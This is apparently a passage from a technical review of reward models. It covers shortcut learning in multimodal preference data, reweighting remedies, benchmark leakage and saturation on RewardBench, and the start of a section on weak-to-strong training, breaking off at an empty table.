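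In 68% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, people preferred the more informative answer, so favoring that answer was usually correct. When Zou and colleagues resampled the benchmark so that favoring the more informative answer was correct only half the time, accuracy dropped to around 55%. The text-only test therefore can't distinguish a dataset-specific shortcut from a general bias that happens to raise scores on the test set. Li, Wen and colleagues also found that the text-only reward models did well on held-out pairs from their own dataset and poorly on the other two, which is further evidence that much of what their models learned was dataset-specific.

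### What the wording gave away

Answer length could help explain why the POVID-trained model did so badly on RLHF-V. The chosen answer was the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. If the test sets have the same proportions, a rule that always prefers the shorter answer would score up to 68.5% on POVID but only about 32% on RLHF-V.

But no rule based on length alone could reach 99.5% on POVID. Li, Wen and colleagues also resampled each test set so that chosen and rejected answers had equal lengths overall, and the text-only models lost only a little accuracy. Zou and colleagues found something similar in their prompted judges. GPT-4o was 59 points more accurate when the better answer was the more informative one than when it was the less informative, and equalising answer lengths reduced that gap to 45 points.

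The way POVID was made seems to have left a subtler clue. When GPT-4V inserted an error, it often added description irrelevant to the question. In the boat example, its version says that the fishing poles are for the men's "leisurely activity" and ends by mentioning their relaxing day on the water. A reward model can learn that extra description marks the rejected answer and apply that rule without using the image. As a stress test, Li, Wen and colleagues made small edits to one pair of answers, and both the ordinary and the text-only reward models then failed to prefer the right answer. This single hand-made example illustrates the shortcut but doesn't show how much of the 100% depended on it.

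Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that the construction of the pairs matters. They left a vision-language model unchanged and trained only a small linear layer on top of its internal representation, so they could try many kinds of training pair with little compute. Their preferred pairs consist of a web caption and a copy with one fact altered, such as a red fence changed to a blue one. The author, length and style stay the same, unlike in POVID, where GPT-4V rewrites the text more freely.

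The layer generalised poorly when trained on other pairs. When Li, Fan and colleagues used human captions as chosen answers and a model's captions of the same images as rejected ones, the trained layer scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. In best-of-n selection, it favoured the more hallucinated captions in every setting they tried. With captions of unrelated images as the rejected answers, it reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained model. Across 540 combinations of training settings, accuracy was always at least 99.5% in distribution, and choosing the best combination by its out-of-distribution accuracy changed the benchmark score by only 0.03 points.

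Text-only preference data can have similar effects on reward models. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) found that which model wrote the answers strongly affected what reward models memorised from one dataset, and that the date of data collection did so for another. The reward models also relied too heavily on features such as length. They memorised the training pairs that contradicted these shortcuts and went back to the shortcuts on unfamiliar pairs, so memorisation and shortcuts can reinforce each other.

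Li, Wen and colleagues suggest that text shortcuts are also easier to learn than visual evidence because an image contains far more detail than a short answer. They varied how many sub-images the reward model could divide each picture into, which controls how much fine detail it receives. With more sub-images, in-distribution accuracy hardly changed, while out-of-distribution accuracy rose for the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V but not for the one trained on VLFeedback. Going from six sub-images to 12 barely reduced dependence on text shortcuts. Larger networks also helped, but the POVID-trained model did poorly on RLHF-V at all three sizes tested, from 2 to 8 billion parameters.

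### Measuring dependence on the text

A text-only model's success on its own dataset doesn't prove that the ordinary model uses the same clues. Li, Wen and colleagues therefore defined a measure called Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD). They train a text-only model on the same pairs and use it to divide an out-of-distribution test set into the pairs it ranks correctly and the pairs it gets wrong. The SFD is the ordinary model's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second:

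$$\text{SFD} = \text{Acc}(\text{text-only model right}) - \text{Acc}(\text{text-only model wrong}).$$

Suppose the text-only model ranks 60 of 100 pairs correctly, and the ordinary model gets 54 of those 60 right but only 16 of the other 40. Its accuracy is 90% on the first group and 40% on the second, so the SFD is 50 points. The overall accuracy of 70% does not show how badly the model does when the wording is misleading. Across the six combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, the SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5.

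SFD can be above zero without a shortcut, because some pairs are hard for every model and some labels are wrong. If two models always identified the better answer but a tenth of the labels were reversed, both would appear to fail on that tenth, and the SFD would be 100 points. Researchers could control for this by dividing the test set according to which pairs a second image-using model, trained on different data, gets wrong. SFD is more informative when researchers compare two training methods on the same test pairs, because the difficulty of the pairs and the label errors are then the same for both.

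### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Li, Wen and colleagues turned the text-only model into part of the training method. They train two copies of the reward model side by side, one with images and one without, and compare their losses on each pair. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss with the image and $\mathcal{L}_t$ the loss without it, the pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t},$$

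and the image-using copy trains on $w\mathcal{L}$ instead of $\mathcal{L}$. The weight acts as a fixed number at each step, so the network can't lower its loss by manipulating the weight. After training, the developers discard the text-only copy, and the reward model costs no more to run than before.

If a pair has a loss of 0.2 with the image and 1.8 without it, the weight is $1.8/(0.2+1.8) = 0.9$. The pair counts for more because the text alone is misleading and the image corrects this. If both losses are 0.2, the weight is 0.5. If the loss is 1.8 with the image and 0.2 without it, the weight is 0.1.

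An appendix relates the weight to information theory. Some uncertainty remains after the model reads the text, and $\rho$ is the share of it that the image removes. On average, the weight is about $1/(2-\rho)$, which ranges from 0.5 when the image removes none of the remaining uncertainty to 1 when it removes all of it. In the first example, the image removes 1.6 of the 1.8 units of loss, so $\rho = 0.89$ and the formula again gives 0.9.

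A useful side effect of the formula is that mislabelled pairs, which often have a high loss in both copies, then get a weight near 0.5. A method that emphasised every difficult pair would train hardest on these labelling errors. The disadvantage is that the formula gives the most weight to visual distinctions the model has already begun to make. A pair that requires the image also gets a weight of only about 0.5 if the image-using copy hasn't yet learned to rank it.

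Reweighting raised average out-of-distribution accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered in-distribution accuracy from 91.4% to 90.2%. The gap between them shrank from 23.2 points to 11.7. The SFD fell in all six combinations. Smaller versions of InternVL2 also improved out of distribution, by 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.8 at 4 billion.

### Selecting the best of 64 answers

Li, Wen and colleagues ran a test closer to practical use. InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question in three benchmarks, and each reward model selected one. MM-Vet covers recognition, reading text in images and general knowledge, LLaVA-Bench covers helpfulness and complex reasoning, and MMHal-V covers hallucination. GPT-4o graded the selected answers.

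| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

The standard RLHF-V model had 87.0% in-distribution accuracy, but selecting answers with it lowered the MM-Vet score from 43.4 to 39.9. Like the other five reward models, it did reduce hallucination. Reweighting raised its MM-Vet score to 44.5, slightly above the score without selection, and improved all three standard models on all three benchmarks. The paper gives no error margins, so the smaller gains, such as 0.6 points for the POVID model on MM-Vet, may be noise, but improvement in all nine comparisons is more persuasive than any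 single gain.

In-distribution accuracy predicted usefulness poorly. POVID's model had a perfect score on its own test set but came last of the three standard models on LLaVA-Bench and MMHal-V. Average accuracy on the other datasets correctly ranked the models on those two benchmarks, but not on MM-Vet, where the POVID model beat the RLHF-V model by almost seven points. Out-of-distribution accuracy helps to identify weak reward models, but models still need to be tested in their intended use.

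Li, Fan and colleagues found a wider gap between the two kinds of test. Two of their trained layers had almost the same benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. When they retrained a layer on the answer-writing model's own errors, using it to select answers lowered the CHAIR score by 5.1 points, although the layer scored worse than before on every reward benchmark.

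### Do the datasets agree on what a good answer is?

Li, Wen and colleagues assume that all three datasets reward the same qualities. If the datasets differ in this, part of the 23-point drop comes from disagreement between their labels rather than from overfitting.

Li, Xie and colleagues list POVID and RLHF-V as covering only visual faithfulness, while their own dataset, VLFeedback, also covers helpfulness and ethics. When they trained their model, they chose the answer with the higher average rating. Suppose one answer gets 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, and another gets 3, 4 and 5. The first wins by 4.33 to 4.00 although it is less faithful to the image. Under RLHF-V's rule, the more faithful answer should win.

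How often this happens is unclear. Li, Xie and colleagues report that helpfulness and faithfulness ratings had similar distributions and suggest that the two may be correlated. Similar distributions don't establish a correlation, though, because the answers rated high for helpfulness may not be the ones rated high for faithfulness.

In their check of GPT-4V's labels against human judgement, people and GPT-4V preferred the same answer in 76% of 200 VLFeedback comparisons, which was also how often people agreed with one another. A person tested on VLFeedback's labels would therefore score about 76%, with a sampling margin of about six points either way. The model trained on RLHF-V scored 87.0% on its own test set and 67.5% on VLFeedback, a drop of 19.5 points. A model that judged like a typical person would have dropped about 11 points. The calculation is only approximate, since a model that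 predicted the majority view could do better than one person, but it suggests that over half of this drop may not be due to overfitting.

The same reasoning doesn't explain the POVID-trained model's score of 47.8% on RLHF-V. Both datasets are about faithfulness, and in both the rejected answer contains errors that the chosen one lacks. Their labels should rarely conflict, so the low score is strong evidence that the model had learned something other than faithfulness. The VLFeedback-trained model's 89.5% on POVID also indicates that the labels of VLFeedback and POVID are compatible on POVID's pairs.

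Still, not all of the fall from 100.0% to 47.8% should count as lost skill. Muffin's natural mistakes may be harder to detect than the errors GPT-4V inserted, and the perfect score didn't measure visual judgement, since the wording alone was enough to score 99.5%. As with M-HalDetect, the fairer comparison is with a judge trained on neither dataset.

Reweighting recovered 10.4 points on other datasets without changing the training labels, which is evidence that label disagreement does not explain the whole drop. However, reweighting can also change which preferences a model learns. In VLFeedback, pairs decided by helpfulness are often the ones a text-only model can rank, and giving them less weight moves the training objective closer to the faithfulness that POVID and RLHF-V reward. Some of the gain could therefore come from closer agreement between the training and test objectives. To separate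 the two explanations, the same annotators would have to relabel a sample from each test set under one set of rules.

The fall in MM-Vet scores has the same two possible causes. Li, Xie and colleagues tuned another vision-language model, Qwen-VL-Chat, by DPO on 1,400 RLHF-V examples. Its hallucination score improved but its MM-Vet score got worse, and they attribute the worse MM-Vet score to RLHF-V's narrow scope. A reward model that has learned to reward only the absence of errors would score an answer that omits a sign as highly as one that reads it correctly. But reweighting recovered 4.6 points on MM-Vet with the same RLHF-V labels, so narrow scope can't be the only cause.

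### Adding preferences about text

Another remedy is to add preference data from outside the image domain. In *RoVRM* (2024), Wang, Gan and colleagues start from the observation that preference pairs about text are far more plentiful than pairs about images, and that many preferences, such as one for clear and relevant answers, should apply to both. They train a reward model in three phases:

1. Preference pairs about text alone, selected from a collection of 340,000.
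2. Preference pairs about images, with a written caption in place of each image.
3. The same kind of pairs with the actual images, about 83,000 of them from a dataset called RLAIF-V.

The caption phase lets the model practise comparing an answer with a description of the scene before it must extract that information from an image. For the first two phases, Wang, Gan and colleagues select pairs whose effect on the network is most like that of the next phase's data. They compute the gradient for each pair (the direction in which it would push the network's parameters) and find the closest matches using optimal transport, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another.

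The table shows the results when LLaVA-1.5-7B generated eight answers to each question and the reward model chose one. The baseline reward model was trained only on the image pairs.

| Reward model | AMBER Hal (%, lower is better) | AMBER Cover (%, higher is better) | LLaVA-Bench (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 50.3 | 66.7 |
| Image pairs only | 29.0 | 50.8 | 73.6 |
| RoVRM | 23.9 | 53.2 | 82.0 |
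| All three kinds of data mixed together | 31.1 | not reported | 74.1 |

The answers selected with RoVRM hallucinated less and mentioned more of the objects in each image, so the gain didn't come from saying less. With reinforcement learning in place of selection, hallucination fell to a similar 23.4%, but coverage of the objects also fell, to 48.2%. In 60 comparisons of selected answers on LLaVA-Bench, people preferred RoVRM's in 27 and the baseline's in 12, with 21 ties.

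The order of training mattered. When Wang, Gan and colleagues trained a reward model on all three kinds of data at once and used it for reinforcement learning, LLaVA's hallucination rate was 38.5%, slightly higher than before any tuning. Using a reward model trained on image pairs alone lowered the rate to 29.1%. The choice of text data also mattered. With a collection focused on helpfulness, the rate after reinforcement learning was 32.7%, worse than with image pairs alone.

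Wang, Gan and colleagues attribute the baseline's weakness to a shortage of image preference data, which seems to conflict with VLFeedback working almost as well with 3,000 instructions as with 79,000. Both results make sense if the baseline's data lacked variety. More pairs of the same kind repeat the same regularities, including the shortcuts, whereas text pairs from another source contain different regularities. RoVRM's results fit this explanation. After the text phases, 5,000 image pairs were enough to match the baseline trained on 83,000, and 20,000 selected text pairs worked better than 40,000.

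*BaseReward* (2025) also found that text preferences improve reward models for images, though it recommends a separate reward model for text-only tasks. *MSRL* (2026) uses captions in the same way, to bridge text and images, for reward models that write out their reasoning. It adds a step that trains the model to reproduce its caption-based judgements from the images themselves.

It is unclear whether RoVRM makes a reward model use the image more. Leaving out the text phase lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by 10.7 points, while leaving out the caption phase lowered it by 4.0, so much of the gain on that benchmark may come from better judgement of answers in general. The paper doesn't report accuracy across preference datasets or results with the images removed. The last phase also still trains on ordinary image pairs, including any clues in their wording. Reweighting targets those clues directly,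 and developers could apply it during RoVRM's final phase because it only changes the weight of each pair.

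## Text reward models built from similar data and scored on a shared benchmark

The POVID-trained model had a perfect score on its own test set but did no better than guessing on RLHF-V's. Developers of text reward models can partly guard against such misleading scores by comparing their models on a public benchmark that most of them did not help build. But many of them train on the same few datasets and check their progress on that one benchmark, so a high score may show only that a model suits the benchmark.

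### RewardBench and its leaderboard

Nathan Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, in 2024. It has 2,985 test items from 23 sources, each a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer. The items fall into four groups (chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning), and a model's score is its pairwise accuracy averaged over the groups. By 2025 the public leaderboard listed 166 reward models.

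A public leaderboard makes both forms of leakage described earlier easier, because anyone can obtain the test items and developers can publish whichever version of a model scores highest. At 93% accuracy on about 3,000 pairs, two equally good versions will often differ by half a point by chance, and the gaps between leading models are often no larger. Other teams may then inherit the winning model's weaknesses by copying its data or starting from the model itself.

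In December 2024, Alibaba's Qwen team compared four reward models on several benchmarks in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*. Athene-RM-70B had the lowest RewardBench score of the four, 88.3, but the highest RMB score, 74.0. RMB covers 49 types of everyday task. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B had the highest RewardBench score, 94.1, but scored only 64.6 on RMB. The Qwen team warned of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They added that a higher benchmark score did not necessarily lead to a better model after reinforcement learning, but gave no figures.

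### Sixteen of the top twenty

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) made a larger comparison, of 31 leading open reward models. The paper comes from Skywork AI, whose first reward models had topped the leaderboard in 2024. RewardBench scores correlated positively overall with scores on newer benchmarks. But as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the newer benchmarks variously rose, fell or stayed the same. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 directly or indirectly used the same base model or had trained on highly similar data. A flaw in that data could therefore affect most of the leading models at once.

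The paper refers to seven newer benchmarks, but its full results table lists six besides RewardBench. The table includes 24 Bradley-Terry models that predate the V2 series. The averages below are calculated from that table and compare the six models that scored under 85 on RewardBench with the eleven that scored over 92.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Under 85 | Over 92 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
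| RewardBench | chat, safety, reasoning | 83 | 94 | 11 |
| RewardBench 2 | similar skills and some new ones, mostly on new prompts | 54 | 74 | 20 |
| PPE Preference | votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | 61 | 61 | 0 |
| PPE Correctness | questions with checkable answers | 58 | 61 | 3 |
| RMB | helpfulness and harmlessness | 65 | 66 | 1 |
| RM-Bench | small errors and resistance to style | 68 | 70 | 2 |
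| JudgeBench | hard questions on knowledge, maths, reasoning and code | 61 | 64 | 3 |

The models with high RewardBench scores were much better on RewardBench 2 but barely better on the other five benchmarks. They were no better on real users' votes. They also tended to be larger, with up to 70 billion parameters, which makes their small or absent gains elsewhere more surprising.

The gain on RewardBench 2 is evidence against simple memorisation, because most of its prompts were unpublished. The high-scoring models had learned something that applied to new prompts but helped little on other kinds of test.

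### One comparison in detail

RM-Bench includes each correct and incorrect answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. In Easy pairs the correct answer has the richer style, in Normal pairs the styles match, and in Hard pairs the incorrect answer has the richer style. A reward model that scores answers only on their content should do about equally well on all three kinds of pairs.

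| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 64.7 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0 | 71.3 | 83.9 | 73.2 | 56.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 67.6 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |

The 8B Skywork model scores 4.1 points higher than OffsetBias on RewardBench but 6.6 points lower on RM-Bench. On RM-Bench's Normal pairs, where both answers have the same style, the two models are only a point apart, so the gap comes entirely from pairs with different styles. A simple bias toward long, formatted answers would raise the Easy score and lower the Hard one, as it seems to have done for the 27B model. The 8B model scored lower on both Easy and Hard pairs than on Normal ones, so that bias alone can't explain its results.

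This comparison is less typical than it looks. The previous version of the same 8B model, trained on nearly the same data, beats OffsetBias on both RewardBench (92.5) and RM-Bench (71.8). Even version 0.2 averages higher than OffsetBias over the six newer benchmarks, 65.1 to 63.5. A stronger example is QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which uses the same base model as Skywork's 27B model but a modified loss. Their RewardBench scores are almost identical, at 94.4 and 94.3. On the five benchmarks other than RewardBench and its successor, QRM-Gemma averages 56.8, the lowest of all 24 models, while Skywork's model averages 65.8.

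In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) traced part of the style problem to the shared data. They trained the smaller Gemma 2 9B on version 0.2 of Skywork's preference pairs. It scored an average of 87.6 on Easy pairs and 42.4 on Hard pairs over five training runs, almost the same as the 27B model in the table. They then estimated how each training pair affected the losses on the three kinds of RM-Bench pair, reweighted the training data accordingly and retrained. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on Easy ones. The same data weights also reduced the style bias in the 2B and 27B Gemma models and, to a lesser extent, in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that much of the bias comes from the data rather than one particular network.

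Their results also show that tuning to one benchmark can lower scores on another. The first version of the method barely changed the overall RM-Bench score and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 1.4 points. A more detailed version, which targeted each subject area separately, raised the overall RM-Bench score by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

### Removing the overlapping prompts

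Skywork's data also contained prompts that matched RewardBench's. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) selected about 82,000 preference pairs from public sources. The RewardBench team later told them that about 5,000 prompts in one source, Magpie Ultra, might overlap with the benchmark. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open language model, had generated these prompts, and the RewardBench team suspected that it had been trained on the benchmark's prompts. Some of the benchmark's prompts come from popular training datasets, so the overlap could have arisen without anyone copying the benchmark itself.

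For version 0.2, the Skywork team removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and retrained both models. The table combines their overlap counts with the later results for the two versions.

| | Version 0.1 | Version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts that match RewardBench | 5,402 | 445 |
| RewardBench prompts with a match | 673 | 460 |
| RewardBench score, 8B model | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| RewardBench score, 27B model | 93.8 | 94.3 |
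| Average of six newer benchmarks, 8B model | 66.4 | 65.1 |
| Average of six newer benchmarks, 27B model | 66.6 | 67.4 |

Both RewardBench scores rose slightly after the removal, although leakage should have inflated the earlier scores. The removal was less complete than the first row suggests, because 460 benchmark prompts still had a match somewhere in the data. When the team removed those matches too, the scores hardly changed.

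One likely reason is that only the prompts overlapped. A model taking RewardBench ranks two particular answers to each prompt. The Magpie pairs had other answers to the same prompts, labelled by another reward model, ArmoRM. Memorising those pairs would not reveal which benchmark answer was correct. Liu and colleagues (2024) suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that differed from RewardBench's, which would explain the small rise. The rise could also be chance, since each score moved by only about half a point.

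Matching prompts are common in preference data. The same check found 15,349 matches in Preference 700K and 2,394 in Nectar, two datasets used to train many models on the leaderboard. ArmoRM, which scores about 90 on RewardBench, labeled 73% of Skywork's original pairs, so Skywork's reward models are not independent of ArmoRM.

Repeated tuning is harder to rule out than copied prompts. After releasing their models, the Skywork team filtered the data further and raised the 27B model's RewardBench score to 96.8. They decided not to release that version yet, partly because they couldn't tell whether the higher score reflected better judgement or overfitting.

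### New prompts in RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed *RewardBench 2* to be harder to fit than its predecessor. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people had typed to chatbots, collected with their consent. The team made sure that none of the prompts overlapped with 20 widely used language-model evaluations. Otherwise, a reward model's score on the benchmark might appear to predict performance on an evaluation only because the two shared questions.

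Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, partly because the format is harder. Most RewardBench 2 items have one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so random guessing gets 25% instead of 50%. The 8B Skywork model ranked 93.1% of RewardBench pairs correctly. If it were as accurate on RewardBench 2 pairs and its errors were independent, it would place the correct answer above all three others $0.931^3 \approx 81\%$ of the time. It actually scored 71.8. The format could therefore explain up to 12 of the 21 points lost, or fewer if the model's errors cluster on the same prompts.

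The remaining loss is concentrated in certain skills. The earlier version of the 8B model scored 96.2 on Focus, which tests whether an answer addresses the question, and 93.3 on Safety. It scored 62.8 on maths and 42.5 on precise instructions, such as writing an answer without the letter "u". Focus and Safety build on parts of the original benchmark, while the instruction test is new. Focus uses new prompts, so the high score there is hard to explain if the model had only memorised RewardBench. The model could still have used a shortcut, because Malik and colleagues created the incorrect Focus answers by having a language model alter the question slightly and answer the altered version. This method comes from LLMBar, one of RewardBench's sources.

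Malik and colleagues see a sign of what they call "metric capture". They trained many reward models without tuning them for either version of the benchmark. Scores on the two versions correlated more closely for these models than for other developers' models, as one would expect if some developers had tuned theirs to the first version. But this evidence is indirect, because other developers' models also differ more in training method and data, which could weaken the correlation even without such tuning.

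### Predicting performance in use

RewardBench 2 scores are good predictors of how reward models perform in best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues had one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each question in seven evaluations covering subjects such as maths, coding and factual knowledge. They then used each of 113 reward models to score the answers and pick the highest-scoring one for each question. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. Scores on the factuality part of the benchmark were the best predictor.

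The benchmark's scores were much less informative about reinforcement learning. The team used 17 reward models to train the same language model, which began with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good models, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved with the same preference data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models helped little. These came from a different model family than the language model being trained, or had been trained on different prompts.

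Other benchmarks had the same limitation in these experiments. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had also found only a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained with it. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using the published reward model directly.

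### Multimodal reward benchmarks

Reward models for images have their own shared benchmarks. VL-RewardBench has 1,247 preference pairs on general questions, hallucination and reasoning, and Multimodal RewardBench has about 5,000 on a wider range of subjects. The previous section described data that raised scores on one multimodal benchmark while lowering them on another. Overlap with training data is a risk here too, but developers can check for it. Li, Fan and colleagues report that their training data shared no prompts with the three benchmarks they used, and only 0.1% of images with Multimodal RewardBench.

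In *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on preference pairs about text, images and video. The model was an early leader on VL-RewardBench, with a reported score of 70.0%, against 62.5% for Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro. It also did well on text, scoring 88.6% on RewardBench and 68.8% on RM-Bench.

Another reward model, R1-Reward, did badly when the test changed from images to video. *VideoRewardBench* (2025) compares several reward models with the general-purpose models they were built from. On image benchmarks, R1-Reward had done better than models that judge without first writing out their reasoning, but on video it scored 15.6% below its starting model. The difficulty of video can't explain this gap, because both were scored on the same test. Training on images but not video seems to have weakened R1-Reward's ability to judge video. UnifiedReward-Think,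 whose training did include video, scored only 0.8% below its starting model.

Gains sometimes carry over from one image benchmark to others. *Rationale Matters* (2026) describes a reward model that beat R1-Reward by 3.3 points on VL-RewardBench and by 3.4 on Multimodal RewardBench. *BaseReward* reports 82.2% on VL-RewardBench, about ten points above R1-Reward, along with a large gain on MM-RLHF's benchmark and second place on Multimodal RewardBench. These results are less likely to come from tuning to a single test, though all three tests use images.

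The evidence that benchmark scores predict practical usefulness is also mixed. Li, Fan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, for general-purpose models prompted to act as judges, VL-RewardBench accuracy correlated above 0.9 with success at best-of-n selection on a set of difficult exam questions. Among their own small reward models, however, benchmark scores were a poor guide to usefulness, as the previous section described.

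### Saturation, noisy labels and different goals

A benchmark becomes less informative as scores approach the maximum. The 4.1-point gap between the 8B Skywork model and OffsetBias is equivalent to about 120 RewardBench pairs, and gaps among the leading models are much smaller, so saturation can make the ranking of the top models unreliable. It can't explain why models averaging 94 on RewardBench were barely better on five other tests than models averaging 83, because RewardBench scores still clearly separated those two groups.

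The 24 older reward models were not close to any limit that noisy labels may have set on the other tests. Chatbot Arena users often disagree, so no model could predict all their votes. But GPT-4o, prompted to act as a judge, beat all 24 on PPE Preference, PPE Correctness and RMB, despite scoring only 86.7 on RewardBench. Skywork's 2025 8B model later scored 77.3 on PPE Preference, where the best of the 24 had scored 64.2.

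The benchmarks also reward different things, which explains more of the pattern. Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets. The one trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes scored highest on PPE Preference, at 69.4, but scored only 58.4 on RM-Bench, where most of the others scored above 65. Chatbot Arena voters may well prefer the richer formatting that RM-Bench treats as a distraction. If so, a model that learned their preferences correctly would lose points there.

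A difference in goals doesn't explain every drop. In RM-Bench's Hard pairs, one answer is better, factually or otherwise, and a reward model that scores below 50% on them is giving style more weight than content. QRM-Gemma's low scores on all five other benchmarks are also hard to explain this way, since those benchmarks disagree with one another.

### Twenty-six million curated pairs

Skywork's second series of reward models improved on every benchmark. The table compares two of them with INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, previously the best open reward model on average.

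| Benchmark | INF-ORM, 70B | Skywork V2, 0.6B | Skywork V2, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 85.2 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 61.3 | 84.1 |
| PPE Preference | 64.2 | 65.3 | 77.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 64.4 | 68.3 | 83.4 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 74.5 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 74.4 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 67.6 | 80.0 |

The 8B model gained only 1.3 points on RewardBench, but between 7.6 and 19.0 points on the other six benchmarks. The 0.6B model scored almost ten points below INF-ORM on RewardBench, but slightly above it on the average of the last five rows. On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, the 8B model scored 86.5%, compared with 54.0% for INF-ORM.

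Liu and colleagues used the same Bradley-Terry loss as before but changed the data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, human annotators checked pairs using search engines and language models. After each round, the team looked for new pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong. Language models labelled these, guided by similar examples that people had already checked. In the second stage, reward models trained on the checked data helped filter or relabel the remaining pairs automatically.

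Variety alone did not produce the gains. A reward model trained on all the public datasets together averaged 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 of the best single dataset. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial training set brought no improvement, but 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of an early version of the collection, were enough for an 8B model to outscore the 70B model. The method of checking labels also mattered. In a test on part of the first stage, checks by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average score by 0.4 points, while checks by annotators who followed the full procedure with outside tools raised it by 3.2.

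Breadth still seems to help when the sources are good. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, Skywork's earlier data was better for safety and focus, and data from the Tulu project was better for factuality. Combining the two gave a higher average score than either alone for every base model they tried. No experiment has trained on equally well-checked labels from a single narrow source, so we don't know how much breadth and label quality each contributed to the V2 results.

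Leakage is unlikely to explain gains this large. The V2 team removed training pairs that shared a run of 13 words with any benchmark prompt, then searched for shorter matches in both prompts and answers. The V2 models may still have a subtler advantage on PPE Preference. The team tested Chatbot Arena votes as one of its public datasets, and if the 26 million pairs also include those votes, the benchmark is partly in-distribution. RewardBench 2 is a cleaner check because it came out after the team's early experiments. The 8B model leads INF-ORM there by 7.6 points, which is less than its lead on the five older tests below it in the table but still substantial.

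## Reward models trained on a weaker model's labels and tested on other preference datasets

Skywork's second series relied on people who could check labels with search engines and other tools. For some tasks, people may be unable to tell which answer is better even with that help. Weak-to-strong training simulates this problem with two language models. Researchers train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels. The teacher then labels new examples in place of a fallible human supervisor, and researchers train a larger model, the student, on those labels alone. They hope the student, which learned more in pretraining, will become more accurate than the teacher instead of copying its mistakes.

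Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this set-up at OpenAI. They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}},$$

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the larger model when it trains on correct labels. With a teacher at 60%, a ceiling of 80% and a student at 70%, the PGR is 50%.

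Reward modelling was the hardest of the three tasks tested. The largest students often recovered over half of the gap on language benchmarks, but usually only about 10% on the preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the true labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student was learning the teacher's habitual mistakes, which work like a shortcut. It was not memorising particular pairs, since it had seen none of them twice.

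According to *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), a student's gain over its teacher roughly equals how far its predictions depart from the teacher's labels (its misfit), so a student that reproduces those labels perfectly gains nothing. Removing the wrong labels only partly helps, because Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that simple filtering can also lower the quality of the remaining questions, which leaves the student weak on hard ones.

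Burns and colleagues tested their students on the same kind of data the students were trained on. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on other preference datasets as well.

### Six datasets and two pairs of models

Le and colleagues used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is longer.

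| Dataset | Category | Training pairs | Chosen answer, average tokens | Chosen answer longer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
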